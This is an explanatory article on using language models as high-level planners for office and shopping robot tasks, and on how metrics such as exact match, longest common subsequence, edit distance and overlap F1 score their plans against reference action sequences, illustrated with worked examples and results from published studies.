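# Language models as high-level planners for office and shopping tasks, and how their plans are scored against reference action sequences

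## What does the test ask a language model to do?

A robot that takes requests in ordinary language has to turn each request into movements of its wheels and arm. In many systems, a *high-level planner* turns the request into an ordered list of steps, the *high-level plan*, and a *low-level controller* turns each step into movements. Large language models are often used as the planner because they learn to predict how text continues from large amounts of writing, a good deal of which describes how to do everyday tasks.

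Researchers can test the planner without a real or simulated robot. They give the model a task, a list of *visible objects* (the things it may assume are in the scene) and a list of *allowed actions* (the only actions its plan may use), and the model must return a plan. A grader then often compares that plan with a *reference plan*, an action sequence that the test's makers stored with the task as its correct answer. The tasks in these tests are set in homes, offices and shops.

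In an example office task, the instruction is "Put the report from the printer in the desk drawer". The visible objects are Printer, Report, Desk, Drawer (closed), Stapler and Chair. The reference plan has six steps: Navigation Printer, PickupObject Report, Navigation Drawer, OpenObject Drawer, PutObject Drawer, CloseObject Drawer. A good planner ignores the stapler and the chair because the task doesn't need them.

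### Planner and controller

The layout and action names follow *LLM-Planner* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model to plan for a simulated household robot. A high-level plan is a list [g0, g1, ..., gT], in which each g pairs an action with an object. In the office plan, g0 is (Navigation, Printer) and g5 is (CloseObject, Drawer).

There are eight actions, seven of which act on objects: picking up, putting down, opening, closing, switching on, switching off and slicing. These seven come from a benchmark of household tasks that Shridhar, Han and colleagues introduced in *ALFRED* (2019). An agent in ALFRED also has five movement actions, such as moving ahead, turning left or looking up. Song and colleagues replace all five with a single action, Navigation, which takes a destination. For example, "Navigation Printer" covers all the steps and turns needed to reach the printer.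 This is mostly why their plans are shorter than ALFRED's recorded demonstrations, which average 50 actions.

The controller's part has a formal statement too. Let I be the instruction, E the environment, L_h the high-level plan and L_l the sequence of small movements. Song and colleagues assume that

P(L_l | I, L_h, E) = P(L_l | L_h, E).

Once the plan exists, the controller no longer uses the instruction. If the plan lacks "CloseObject Drawer", the drawer stays open, even if the user asked for it to be closed. This is a good reason to grade plans on their own, because the robot can carry out only the parts of the request that the plan includes.

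Newer robots still separate planning from execution, but a correct plan guarantees less about what the robot does. In the systems that *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes, a model that handles both images and text produces a trajectory sketch or a series of waypoints, and an execution stage converts it into continuous motion. The execution stage usually also has access to the planner's internal encoding of the images and the instruction, so its training doesn't force it to rely on the plan. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) examines a similar arrangement, in which a planner directs modules that can themselves map instructions and camera images to movements. Some systems drop the separation. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that the strongest general-purpose models can also issue robot actions directly, though their reliability varies by task. A list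 of action-object pairs is therefore one of several possible interfaces, and the easiest to grade on paper.

### The prompt, part by part

LLM-Planner used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with no further training, so the prompt, the text that the model continues, had to include all the necessary information about the format. The paper's appendix gives the prompt's wording.

The prompt opens with a task explanation, "Create a high-level plan for completing a household task", and the rest of the sentence limits the plan to the allowed actions and visible objects. It then lists the eight action names after the words "Allowed actions are" (the paper's worked example has a colon instead of "are"). The names vary slightly, with ToggleObjectOn in the prompt and ToggleOnObject in the body of the paper. A person would read these as the same action, but a program that compares strings would count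 a mismatch.

The prompt then gives solved examples. Song and colleagues drew 100 training tasks from ALFRED's 21,023, and for each new task a retrieval program picks the nine with the most similar instructions. The program uses BERT, an older language model, to convert each instruction into a list of numbers, then finds the examples whose lists are closest to the new task's. For "cook a potato", a plan for cooking an egg is more useful than one for cleaning a plate. In the paper's own check, choosing examples at random instead cut planning accuracy by more than half.

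The new task follows the examples, under the label "Task description:". An optional line gives step-by-step instructions, which human annotators wrote while watching a recording of the task. When this line is included, the annotators have already done part of the planning. "Completed plan:" lists the steps the agent has already carried out, and "Visible objects are" lists the objects it has observed. The prompt ends with "Next plan:", and the model continues from there.

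In Song and colleagues' example, the task is to cook a potato and put it into the recycle bin. The agent has completed thirteen steps and holds the cooked potato. The list of visible objects contains a microwave, a fridge, the potato and a garbage can. The model continues with "Navigation garbagecan, PutObject potato garbagecan", which is sensible because no recycle bin is listed.

In that output, PutObject takes two objects, the thing and its destination, although the formal definition allows only one object per step. The office reference plan follows the definition. "PutObject Drawer" names the destination and omits the report, because the agent is holding nothing else. A planner could also write "PutObject Report" or "PutObject Report Drawer" for the same act, so a test that compares text has to choose one form and make it clear. Small formatting choices can also affect the plans themselves.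 Song and colleagues tested quotation marks, brackets, plain English ("Pick up") and different separators on their 100 examples, and kept the bare "PickupObject".

Besides using a prompt to keep GPT-3 to the format, Song and colleagues raised the probability of words that name allowed actions and observed objects, so that GPT-3 would replace "lamp" in an instruction with the name of the particular kind of lamp in the room. A text-only test does not adjust these probabilities, so the model must learn the vocabulary from the text.

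"Visible" means different things in different tests. Ai2, the institute behind the AI2-THOR simulator in which ALFRED's homes run, counts an object as visible when it is in the camera's frame and close enough to the agent. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study that uses ALFRED tasks, supplies a list of the objects within 1.5 metres, alongside the camera images. LLM-Planner's list holds everything that an object detector has recognised with more than 80 per cent confidence since the task began, including things now behind the agent, and omits whatever the detector missed. In the office task, the list is correct and complete, and it includes the state of the drawer. LLM-Planner's lists contain only names, so the model has to guess whether a fridge is shut.

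### Static planning and replanning

In *static planning*, the model writes the whole plan before the agent acts, and the agent follows it without changes. In *replanning*, the model revises the plan during execution in response to what happens. LLM-Planner can do either, and it uses the lines for completed steps and observed objects for replanning.

The system queries the model again if an action fails or if the current step is still unfinished after a fixed number of time steps. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the potato again. The first plan sends the agent straight to a potato, which it cannot find. By then it has seen a fridge, so "fridge" is added to the prompt, and the new plan is to go to the fridge, open it and look inside. Later, when the agent cannot find a recycle bin, the model adds the garbage can to the plan in the same way.

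The office task combines features of both. It supplies the object list, as LLM-Planner's replanning prompt does, but requires a single plan in advance, so the model cannot adjust if the printer tray turns out to be empty. This combination makes grading simple, since there is exactly one plan per task, but it also makes it very important that the object list is correct.

### Writing a plan or ranking actions

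In LLM-Planner, the language model writes the plan itself. The main alternative is to have the model choose from a list of actions, and the best-known system that does this is SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from the concern that free text may be useless to a robot. For example, a language model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple might propose going to a nearby store to buy one.

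SayCan starts from a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the language model gives the probability that the description is the right next step for the instruction, and a value function estimates from earlier trials how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. SayCan repeats this process until "done" has the highest product.

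This example uses the office task with invented numbers. The robot stands across the room from the printer. The language model gives PickupObject Report a probability of 0.5 and Navigation Printer 0.3. The value functions estimate a 0.05 chance of grasping the report, which is out of reach, and a 0.9 chance of driving to the printer successfully. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.025 for picking up the report and 0.27 for going to the printer, so the robot drives to the printer.

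SayCan has the advantage of selecting only steps that the robot has a skill for. But it relies on the strong assumption that somebody can list all the admissible actions in advance, and so knows which objects are in the scene. Song and colleagues object that a robot in an unfamiliar home has no such list. The list also gets long, since eight actions and six office objects make 48 pairs, and ALFRED's 115 object types would make 920, not counting PutObject actions that take two objects. When Song and colleagues adapted SayCan to ALFRED, they gave it the true list of objects for each scene, and it still needed 22 calls to the language model per task, compared with seven for LLM-Planner.

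A planner that writes freely needs no such list, but its steps may be impossible to carry out or even to read. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* that a step may be in the wrong form ("I first walk to the bedroom"), use words that the simulator does not recognise, or be ambiguous, as when "open TV" should be "switch on TV". They let the model write freely and then replaced each step with the admissible action closest to it in meaning, which again requires a list of admissible actions. Together with better-chosen examples and step-by-step correction, this replacement raised the share of executable plans from 18 to 79 per cent, though human judges found the resulting plans somewhat less correct.

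Ahn and colleagues compared SayCan with a version that wrote each step freely and then matched it to an available action. Human raters accepted 84 per cent of SayCan's plans and 74 per cent of the other version's. The gap was widest, at 64 against 36 per cent, on instructions where the right plan depends on the robot's current state. There were only eleven of these instructions, so the difference was three tasks.

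The office task falls between the two approaches. The model writes freely, but it gets the action names and object names, though not a list of which pairs make sense. It therefore has to avoid steps like "SliceObject Stapler" on its own, even though they use only permitted words.

### Preconditions and effects

Whether a step can be carried out depends on the steps before it. The standard vocabulary for this comes from automated planning, a field much older than language models. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) defines a notation for planning competitions in which each action has a *precondition*, which must be true before the action can happen, and an *effect*, which is what the action changes. Anything the effect does not mention stays the same. In the manual's example, a briefcase must be at home before it can be moved from there to the office. The move also takes everything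 inside the briefcase to the office, including a paycheck that the owner may have wanted to leave at home.

A plan has *executability* if a program can parse every step and each step's preconditions hold when that step is due to run. It achieves *task success* if the scene is in the required state at the end.

The table shows the office plan in this vocabulary. At the start, the agent's hand is empty, the report is in the printer tray, and the drawer is closed.

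| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation Printer | There is a clear route to the printer | The agent is at the printer, with the report within reach |
| PickupObject Report | The report is within reach; the hand is empty | The agent holds the report; the tray is empty |
| Navigation Drawer | There is a clear route to the drawer | The agent is at the drawer and still holds the report |
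| OpenObject Drawer | The drawer is within reach and closed; nothing blocks it | The drawer is open |
| PutObject Drawer | The agent holds the report; the drawer is within reach, open and large enough | The report is in the drawer; the hand is empty |
| CloseObject Drawer | The drawer is within reach and open; nothing blocks it | The drawer is closed, with the report inside |

Most of these conditions have counterparts in the simulator. According to Ai2's *interactive physics*, a pickup fails if something obstructs the agent's hand, and the agent can normally place an object only in or on a suitable receptacle. Ai2's *object state changes* adds that a drawer or door fails to open or close if it hits another object. An empty hand is a common condition in planning. *LASP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of planning with language models, gives it as a precondition for lifting a block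 from a table.

The fifth step depends most on the others, and no step depends on the sixth. Before the fifth step, the agent must be holding the report (step two), be at the drawer (step three) and have opened it (step four). Without "OpenObject Drawer", the plan would still make sense in English, because "put it in the drawer" implies opening it first, but the agent couldn't put the report in the closed drawer.

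*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines action sequencing with three inputs: the initial state, the goal, and a transition model, which determines what each action does to the scene. It tests the prediction of preconditions and effects as a separate ability. The office prompt gives the model an initial state, a goal and eight action names, but does not say what each action does. The model has to work that out from the names and from what it has learned about objects such as drawers. A wrong plan can therefore come from not knowing how an action works or from putting the actions in the wrong order, and the plan alone may not reveal which.

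The table also assumes that an agent can open a drawer while holding something, which the action names don't specify. In LLM-Planner's examples, the agent opens a microwave while holding an egg. But the real robot used by Ahn and colleagues had one arm, so after taking a bag of chips out of a drawer, it had to put the chips on the counter, close the drawer, and pick the chips up again. For such a robot, the office reference plan fails at the fourth step. A better plan would open the drawer first: Navigation Drawer, OpenObject Drawer, Navigation Printer, PickupObject Report, Navigation Drawer, PutObject Drawer, CloseObject Drawer. This plan has seven steps instead of the reference's six, but the result is the same: the report is in the closed drawer.

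## How is a plan scored against a reference sequence?

The seven-step plan (plan A) gets the report into the closed drawer but differs from the reference plan, so its score depends on how the grader compares the two. Plan B is the reference plan without "OpenObject Drawer": Navigation Printer, PickupObject Report, Navigation Drawer, PutObject Drawer, CloseObject Drawer. It fails at its fourth step because the drawer is still shut. A useful scoring method should rate plan A above plan B.

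A grader splits the model's text into steps, maps the names in them to known actions and objects, compares the result with the reference plan, and averages the scores over all tasks. The splitting and mapping steps can affect a score as much as the comparison formula, though the formula gets most of the attention.

### Splitting the text into steps

Models often add numbers, introductions or explanations to their steps. Suppose a model returns the office reference plan word for word under the line "Here is the plan:". If the parser treats that line as a step, the plan no longer equals the reference. A grader that compares position by position would find no matches, because every real step is one place too late. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, compares answers by position and reports that one missing or shifted line can reduce a whole row's score to zero.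 Better parsing of the same outputs raised one model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) generated answers to 1,319 school mathematics questions once, then scored the same text with three rules for finding the final answer. Accuracy ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 per cent depending on the rule. A parser has more chances to make a mistake on a plan, because it has to find every step rather than a single number.

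The text may also stop too soon. The model that Verma tested scored 0.08 per cent with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024. Li and colleagues found that common parsing errors in household plans included unfinished action sequences and actions with the wrong number of objects.

The test's makers then have to decide how much to repair a plan before scoring it. Jansen (2020), in *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, removed doubled words and changed "pick" to "pick up". Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, went further and deleted steps that matched no permitted action, named objects that did not exist or repeated the previous step. The office has no cabinet, so that rule would delete "OpenObject Cabinet" from an office plan, and the score would be for a better plan than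 the one the model wrote.

### Matching names

Some differences in wording are easy to remove. *VerifyLLM* (2025), a system for checking robot plans, converts actions to lower case and drops prepositions. Differences in object names are harder to remove. The office instruction uses "desk drawer", but the object list has "Drawer". A model that writes "Desk Drawer" in all four drawer steps has the right plan, but a strict string comparison matches only two of the six steps.

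Jansen tested how much the strictness of the matching rule affects scores. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and an older kind of neural network to turn ALFRED instructions into plans, then scored the same outputs under two rules. The strict rule required every word of an object's name to match, while the permissive rule required only one shared word, so "lamp" matched "desk lamp". Under the permissive rule, GPT-2's share of fully correct plans rose from 22.2 to 26.1 per cent and the older network's from 17.1 to 23.6 per cent, which narrowed the gap between them from 5.1 percentage points to 2.5.

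The permissive rule can also accept real errors. If the office reference called the drawer "Desk Drawer", a plan that left the report on the desk would still count as a match. *UniPlan* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots, lists more careful methods. Comparing spelling is the fastest but cannot handle differences in meaning, and asking a language model to align the names is the slowest but most accurate.

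*HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest change. Its planner's exact match on 812 ALFRED tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.64 with the addition of a module that looks up which objects exist in the scene and picks the closest in meaning. A version of the score that ignores objects also rose, from 0.64 to 0.91, so the module must have changed which actions the planner chose as well as the object names.

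### Exact match

Let the model's plan be P = (p1, ..., pm) and the reference plan R = (r1, ..., rn). *Exact match* is

EM(P, R) = 1 if m = n and every p_i = r_i, and 0 otherwise.

Song and colleagues call the average of this score over tasks *high-level planning accuracy*. They report one number for static planning but a range for replanning, because the plan changes as the agent runs and the controller's failures affect it. The lower figure is the score for the full generated plan, whether or not the controller carried it out. The upper figure is the score for the plan that the controller had successfully executed when the task ended. The range was 33.8 to 55.9 per cent in rooms absent from the training data, with only the goal as instruction.

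Plans A and B both score 0. Korchemnyi and colleagues argue that exact match would equal the success rate if the robot executed every action perfectly. That holds only if each task has a single correct plan, but plan A is correct even though it doesn't match the reference.

A more lenient version of exact match gives credit for each step that is identical to the reference step in the same position. Jansen reports both. Plan A scores 0 of 6 because none of its steps is in the reference position, and plan B scores 3 of 6. One extra or missing step near the start shifts every step after it, and Jansen found such shifts in 22 of 100 wrong plans.

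### Longest common subsequence

A *common subsequence* is a list of steps that occurs in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is the length of the longest one, then

LCS score = L / max(m, n).

*VirtualHome* (2018), which introduced a simulator of household activities, scored its generated programs this way, and Huang and colleagues adopted its measure. Because the measure allows gaps, an extra step no longer prevents the steps after it from matching.

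The longest common subsequence of plan A and the reference is Navigation Printer, PickupObject Report, Navigation Drawer, PutObject Drawer, CloseObject Drawer. It has five steps, and plan A, the longer of the two sequences, has seven, so the score is 5/7 = 0.71. Plan B consists of exactly those five steps, so its longest common subsequence with the reference is the same. Here the reference is longer, with six steps, so the score is 5/6 = 0.83.

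*VirtualHome* also computes the score for actions alone and for objects alone, which shows whether a model chooses the wrong actions or the wrong objects. In the office example, both variants give the same 0.71 and 0.83. Korchemnyi and colleagues add the longest common subarray, which allows no gaps. Its length is three for both plans (Navigation Printer, PickupObject Report, Navigation Drawer), so it doesn't distinguish between them.

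### Edit distance

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one plan into the other. Porfirio and colleagues report the raw number d. *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides it by the length of the longer program. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity:

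edit similarity = 1 − d / max(m, n).

Turning plan A into the reference requires deleting its first two steps and inserting "OpenObject Drawer" before "PutObject Drawer". These three edits give a similarity of 1 − 3/7 = 0.57. Plan B needs one insertion, so its similarity is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

Edit distance suits the purpose of Porfirio and colleagues, who wanted sequences like those a person would write. Their system drafts a robot's action sequence, which the user then corrects in a drag-and-drop editor, so the number of edits roughly measures the user's work. Edit distance is harder to justify as a test of whether a plan works.

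### Overlap regardless of order

The last of the step-based measures ignores order. Let c be the number of steps that the two plans share, counting a repeated step as often as it appears in both. Precision is c/m, the share of the model's steps that are in the reference. Recall is c/n, the share of the reference steps that the model included. Their harmonic mean is

overlap F1 = 2c / (m + n).

Plan A contains all six reference steps and one extra trip to the drawer, so its F1 is 12/13 = 0.92. Plan B contains five of the six steps and nothing extra, so its F1 is 10/11 = 0.91. Plan A, the working plan, is now ahead, but only by about 0.01. F1 ignores order, so a reversed reference plan, which closes the drawer first and goes to the printer last, would score 1.

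*EmbodiedBrain* (2025), which trains models to plan for robots, computes both an overlap F1 and an F1 based on the longest common subsequence (LCS). A language model, GPT-5-mini, decides which steps match. Before scoring, the grader removes navigation and search steps from both plans. In the office example, plan A without navigation has the same four steps as the reference in a different order, so its overlap F1 is 1. Plan B's is 6/7 = 0.86. The ordinary LCS scores become tied at 3/4.

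Porfirio and colleagues use a related measure, *plan difference*, which counts the actions found in only one of the two plans. If repeats don't count, plan A has a difference of 0 and plan B has a difference of 1. *VerifyLLM* reports missing and extra actions separately, which would be more informative here because it would show that plan B's one difference is a missing action. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) compromises on order by giving a correct step in the wrong place half the weight of one in the right place.

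### Why the failing plan scores higher

The table collects the scores, with every navigation step included.

| Measure | Formula | Plan A (works) | Plan B (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same step in same position | matches / n | 0/6 = 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| LCS score | L / max(m, n) | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Edit similarity | 1 − d / max(m, n) | 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 |
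| Overlap F1 | 2c / (m + n) | 12/13 = 0.92 | 10/11 = 0.91 |

The LCS score and edit similarity both rate the failing plan clearly higher, partly because of step order. Plan A contains "OpenObject Drawer", but it comes before the trip to the printer, so it can't be part of the longest common subsequence. Edit distance has no operation for moving a step, so a moved step counts as a deletion and an insertion, which is twice the penalty for leaving the step out.

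Plan A also scores worse because it visits the drawer twice. The extra visit raises the denominator of the LCS score from six to seven and adds a third edit to the edit distance. Overlap F1 doesn't depend on order, so only the extra visit counts against plan A, and it lowers the score slightly less than plan B's missing step does.

None of the formulas accounts for preconditions, and all of them weight each step equally. A plan that omits only "CloseObject Drawer" from the reference gets the same LCS score, edit similarity and overlap F1 as plan B, which omits "OpenObject Drawer", even though, unlike plan B, it gets the report into the drawer and its only fault is leaving the drawer open. *VirtualHome* acknowledges that the LCS score does not measure whether a program is valid, so it also reports executability.

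The score also depends on which working plan is used as the reference. If the reference were plan A, the six-step plan and plan B would both get an LCS score of 0.71, even though only one of them works. Some newer tests try to avoid this problem. *Robobench* (2025) uses a partial-order reference, and *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model judge hints about acceptable swaps and alternative names.

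### Text similarity and KAS

When the steps are English sentences, a grader can't compare action-object pairs directly. *On Grounded Planning for Embodied Tasks with Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a task of this kind, G-PlanET, built from ALFRED. The model receives a goal and a table of the types, positions, rotations and containers of the objects in the room. It must write steps such as "Turn right and walk to the stove".

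The usual measures for generated text, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that two texts share. Lin and colleagues point out that a plan therefore gets credit if its first step resembles the reference's last step. They also note that "turn to the left" differs from "turn to the right" by only one word, though the robot ends up somewhere else. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, also treats these two instructions as similar because the representations of "left" and "right" are very similar.

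They therefore score plans step by step. The grader pairs each step with the reference step in the same position, cuts extra steps, and repeats the last step if the plan is too short. For each pair, it computes two measures designed for image captions. CIDEr compares short word sequences and gives less weight to those that are common across the collection. SPICE converts each sentence into a graph of objects and their relations and compares the graphs.

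The third measure is their own, the Key Action Score or *KAS*. A program extracts a set of key action phrases from the model's step, Ŝ_i, and another from the reference step, S_i. Then

KAS_i = |Ŝ_i ∩ S_i| / |Ŝ_i|,

and the plan's score is the average over its steps. The matching uses hand-written rules and a dictionary, so that "turn to the left" counts as "turn left". It gives partial credit for compound names, such as "table" for "coffee table".

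KAS gives credit for matching action phrases, while CIDEr gives credit for shared wording. Suppose the reference step is "Turn left and walk to the shelves" and the model writes "Turn left and walk to the stove". CIDEr gives credit for words such as "and walk to the", even though the robot goes to the wrong place. If KAS extracts one phrase for turning and one for walking, only the turn matches and the score is 0.5. KAS is a precision score, so it doesn't penalize omissions, and a step that says only "Turn left" would score 1. Lin and colleagues chose to ignore omissions because many ALFRED annotations contain more detail than a plan needs.

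In unseen rooms, the larger version of BART, a small language model trained on the task, had a KAS of 0.41 when it received only the goal and 0.44 with the object table. Its KAS rose to 0.65 when it wrote one step at a time, with its earlier steps added to the input. The table and the step-by-step method improved scores on all three measures, but the top few models were so close that each measure ranked a different one first.

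The step-by-step pairing brings back the problem with positions. If each office step counts as one key phrase with no partial credit, Plan A scores 0, because the grader cuts its seventh step and none of the other six is in the right place. Plan B has only five steps, so the grader repeats "CloseObject Drawer" to fill the sixth place, where it happens to be correct. Plan B scores 4/6 = 0.67, and one of those four matches is the step the grader added.

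Lin and colleagues also tried giving early steps more weight, reasoning that a robot can seldom recover from a wrong start. The weights follow a geometric distribution, in which a step preceded by x others has weight p(1 − p)^x. With p = 0.5 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, plan B's score rises to 0.90 because its first three steps are correct. The fourth step, which makes the plan fail, has only about 6 per cent of the weight.

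### Averaging over tasks

A test usually reports an average score, which can differ a lot between measures for the same set of plans. Korchemnyi and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B, a small open model, 200 tasks that each involved moving two objects. Its plans averaged 0.34 on exact match and 0.84 on longest common subsequence. The plans had most of the right steps in the right order, but about two thirds of them had at least one mismatch. Neither score measures the share of plans that would have worked.

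The average score also depends on whether the grader counts plans that cannot be parsed and whether it averages over tasks or steps. Suppose that 45 plans out of 100 match the reference and another 10 cannot be parsed. Accuracy is 45 per cent if the unparsed plans count as failures and 50 per cent if the grader leaves them out. If a two-step plan is fully correct and an eight-step plan is half correct, the average over tasks is 0.75, but the average over steps is 0.6 because only 6 of the 10 steps are correct.

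A model can get most steps right but few whole plans. Under strict scoring, Jansen's GPT-2 got 65.8 per cent of steps and 22.2 per cent of plans right. ALFRED plans average 7.5 steps in his version of the data, and if errors were independent, only about 4 per cent of plans that long would be fully correct. The errors must therefore cluster in some plans. Position-by-position scoring itself produces such clusters, because one extra step can cause all the later steps to be counted as errors.

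## How well do models plan office and shopping tasks?

No published benchmark appears to test office and shopping tasks in the full format described above, with allowed actions, visible objects and a reference plan for each task. In their 2024 survey of planning with language models, Li and colleagues describe the environments in which researchers test planners for robots and simulated agents as "narrowly limited to home tasks". Office and shopping tasks therefore have no exact-match or LCS scores to compare with the household ones.

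The closest evidence comes from robots and simulated agents that ran errands in offices and shops. Most of the studies used human judges, simulators or lists of pass criteria to score the errands. The results roughly show how often a model chooses sensible steps, but not how its plans would score against a reference action sequence. Several tests also depend on how well the agent sees and steers, so a failed errand doesn't always mean the plan was bad.

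### Plans for office errands

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan in an office kitchen and in a mock-up of it, where the robot had learned its skills. Their 101 instructions involved 15 objects and five locations, and ranged from "Let go of the coke can" to requests that take more than ten steps. The language model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Three people judged each plan, and it passed if two of them agreed that it could achieve the instruction. Steps could come in any order the task allowed, so if the instruction was to bring a sponge and throw away a can, the robot could do either first. Raters using this standard could accept plan A, the working office plan that scores 0 on exact match.

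SayCan's plans had an acceptance rate of 84 per cent in the mock kitchen and 81 per cent in the real one. The robot completed 74 per cent of the tasks in the mock kitchen and 60 per cent in the real one. Moving to the real kitchen therefore hardly affected the planning, but it made the execution much less reliable. The gap between planning and execution was largest in a separate set of 21 requests involving a drawer, where every plan was right but the robot completed a third of the requests.

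Results varied widely by kind of instruction. All 15 plans passed when the difficulty was an unusual verb, as in "Restock the rice chips on the far counter". When the difficulty was a general noun, as in "Bring me a fruit", 10 of 15 passed. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the number of options, since the robot had 20 objects and places to choose from but only six verbs. Of the 15 longest requests, 11 got a good plan, and most of the failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. The system also had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. When the language model was replaced with FLAN, a smaller Google model, the share of good plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 70 per cent.

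A whole office floor is harder to describe in a list than a kitchen with 15 objects. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) used a real floor with 37 rooms and about 150 pieces of furniture, equipment and loose objects. It represented the floor as a *scene graph*, a map that records which room each thing is in, what state it is in and what the robot can do with it. The full map took 6,731 tokens, so the planner, OpenAI's GPT-4, started from an 878-token version that showed only the rooms and how they connect. It then opened rooms on the map one at a time and closed those that contained nothing useful.

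Rana and colleagues first tested whether GPT-4 could find things this way in the office. It succeeded in 13 of 15 simple searches, such as "I printed a document but I don't know which printer has it", and in 11 of 15 harder ones that needed some inference, such as finding the desk of a postdoc who owns a husky. People succeeded in all 30 searches, and the older GPT-3.5 succeeded in one. GPT-4 consistently failed when the request contained a negation, such as finding an office without a cabinet. Ahn and colleagues had found the same weakness in PaLM. GPT-4 also made mistakes when it had to count things or compare distances.

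The system then planned 30 office errands. Half were simple, such as putting a printed document on Will's desk, and half were long, such as washing the dishes from the lunch table and putting the clean cutlery in a drawer. Each plan was judged separately for correctness and executability. Correctness depended mainly on whether the plan had the right goal and resembled what a person would do, and executability on whether it could be carried out under the constraints recorded in the map. Plan B, which never opens the drawer, might count as correct, but it would not be executable.

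| Version | Simple: correct | Simple: executable | Long: correct | Long: executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with a simulator checking each draft | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Two versions without the simulator | 14 of 15 (both) | 2 and 12 of 15 | 5 and 10 of 15 | 0 and 2 of 15 |

The simulator ran each draft on the map and returned a message such as "cannot pick up banana" if the fridge was still shut. GPT-4 could then revise the plan up to five times. Of the two versions without the simulator, one generated every movement between rooms itself, and the other used a path-finding program for the route. Neither produced more than two executable plans for the 15 long errands.

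This is the most relevant office result for static planning. Without feedback, GPT-4 often wrote a long plan with the right goal, but the plan almost always included at least one step that the robot couldn't carry out. The result is from 2023, with 15 tasks in each group, so it is better evidence of the kind of mistake than of how often a current model would make it.

Another way to judge a planner is to count how often a person has to correct it. *RoboVQA* (2023) introduced a collection of videos in which robots and people carry out requests in three office buildings, with questions and answers about what is happening and what should happen next. A small model (383 million parameters) trained on this collection proposed the steps of a task one at a time. When a step was wrong, a person supplied the right one and the task continued.

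Across 100 recorded tasks with 854 steps, the intervention rate was 44 per cent, or nearly four corrections per task. In ten live tasks, with a human operator moving the robot, it was about 48 per cent, plus or minus 9 percentage points. In position-by-position scoring, one early mistake can ruin the score for the rest of the plan. Counting corrections avoids this, but it can't show whether the planner would have noticed the mistake and recovered without help.

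*ThinkAct* (2025) scores written answers to 1,893 RoboVQA questions with BLEU, which measures word overlap. A recent "RoboVQA score" may therefore measure wording, which isn't comparable with the intervention rates. *RoboBrain* (2025) has its own similar test, which includes office scenes, but uses GPT-4o as the judge, aiming for a more accurate assessment than BLEU gives.

### Errands that involve other people

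In SayCan's kitchen and on SayPlan's map, the objects stay where they are and nobody else does anything. An office robot also has to deal with people who leave their desks or take a while to answer. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), the company Andon Labs tested this by asking a wheeled robot to deliver butter to a colleague. The robot has a camera and a tray but no arms.

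The model receives photographs and a map and chooses one action at a time, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a picture, sending a message, waiting or returning to the charger. It can replan after every action. The six models each tried five partial tasks and one complete delivery, with five attempts per task. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

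| Task | What counts as success | Best result by a model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | Reaches the exit and moves close to the boxes | 100% (three models) | 100% |
| Identify the butter | Names the bag marked as needing refrigeration | 80% (Grok 4) | 100% |
| Notice an absence | Sees that the recipient is not at the desk, then asks or keeps looking | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for pickup | Waits, or announces that it will wait, until the recipient has the butter | 20% (three models) | 67% |
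| Plan a route | Reaches the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 60% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 100% |
| Complete delivery | Collects the butter, delivers it with confirmation and returns to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% (four models) | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the models, at 40 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37 and GPT-5 at 30. The people averaged 95 per cent. With five attempts per task, Gemini succeeded 12 times out of 30 and Claude 11, so the order of the top models means little. The gap between models and people is much too large to be explained by the small number of attempts. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about robots and physical spaces, averaged only 27 per cent.

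Some of the individual scores are poor guides to planning ability. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 per cent on route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot could drift around the corner. In the butter task, one attempt counted as a failure even though Claude had already identified the right bag in its reasoning. The robot turned too far while trying to get a better look, and the model gave up without answering.

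Only 3 of 30 attempts at waiting passed, and the failures more clearly come from the plan itself. In one failed attempt, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. A written plan with this error would be missing a waiting step between delivering and leaving. None of the eight household actions could express waiting, so a reference plan in the earlier format wouldn't include that step either.

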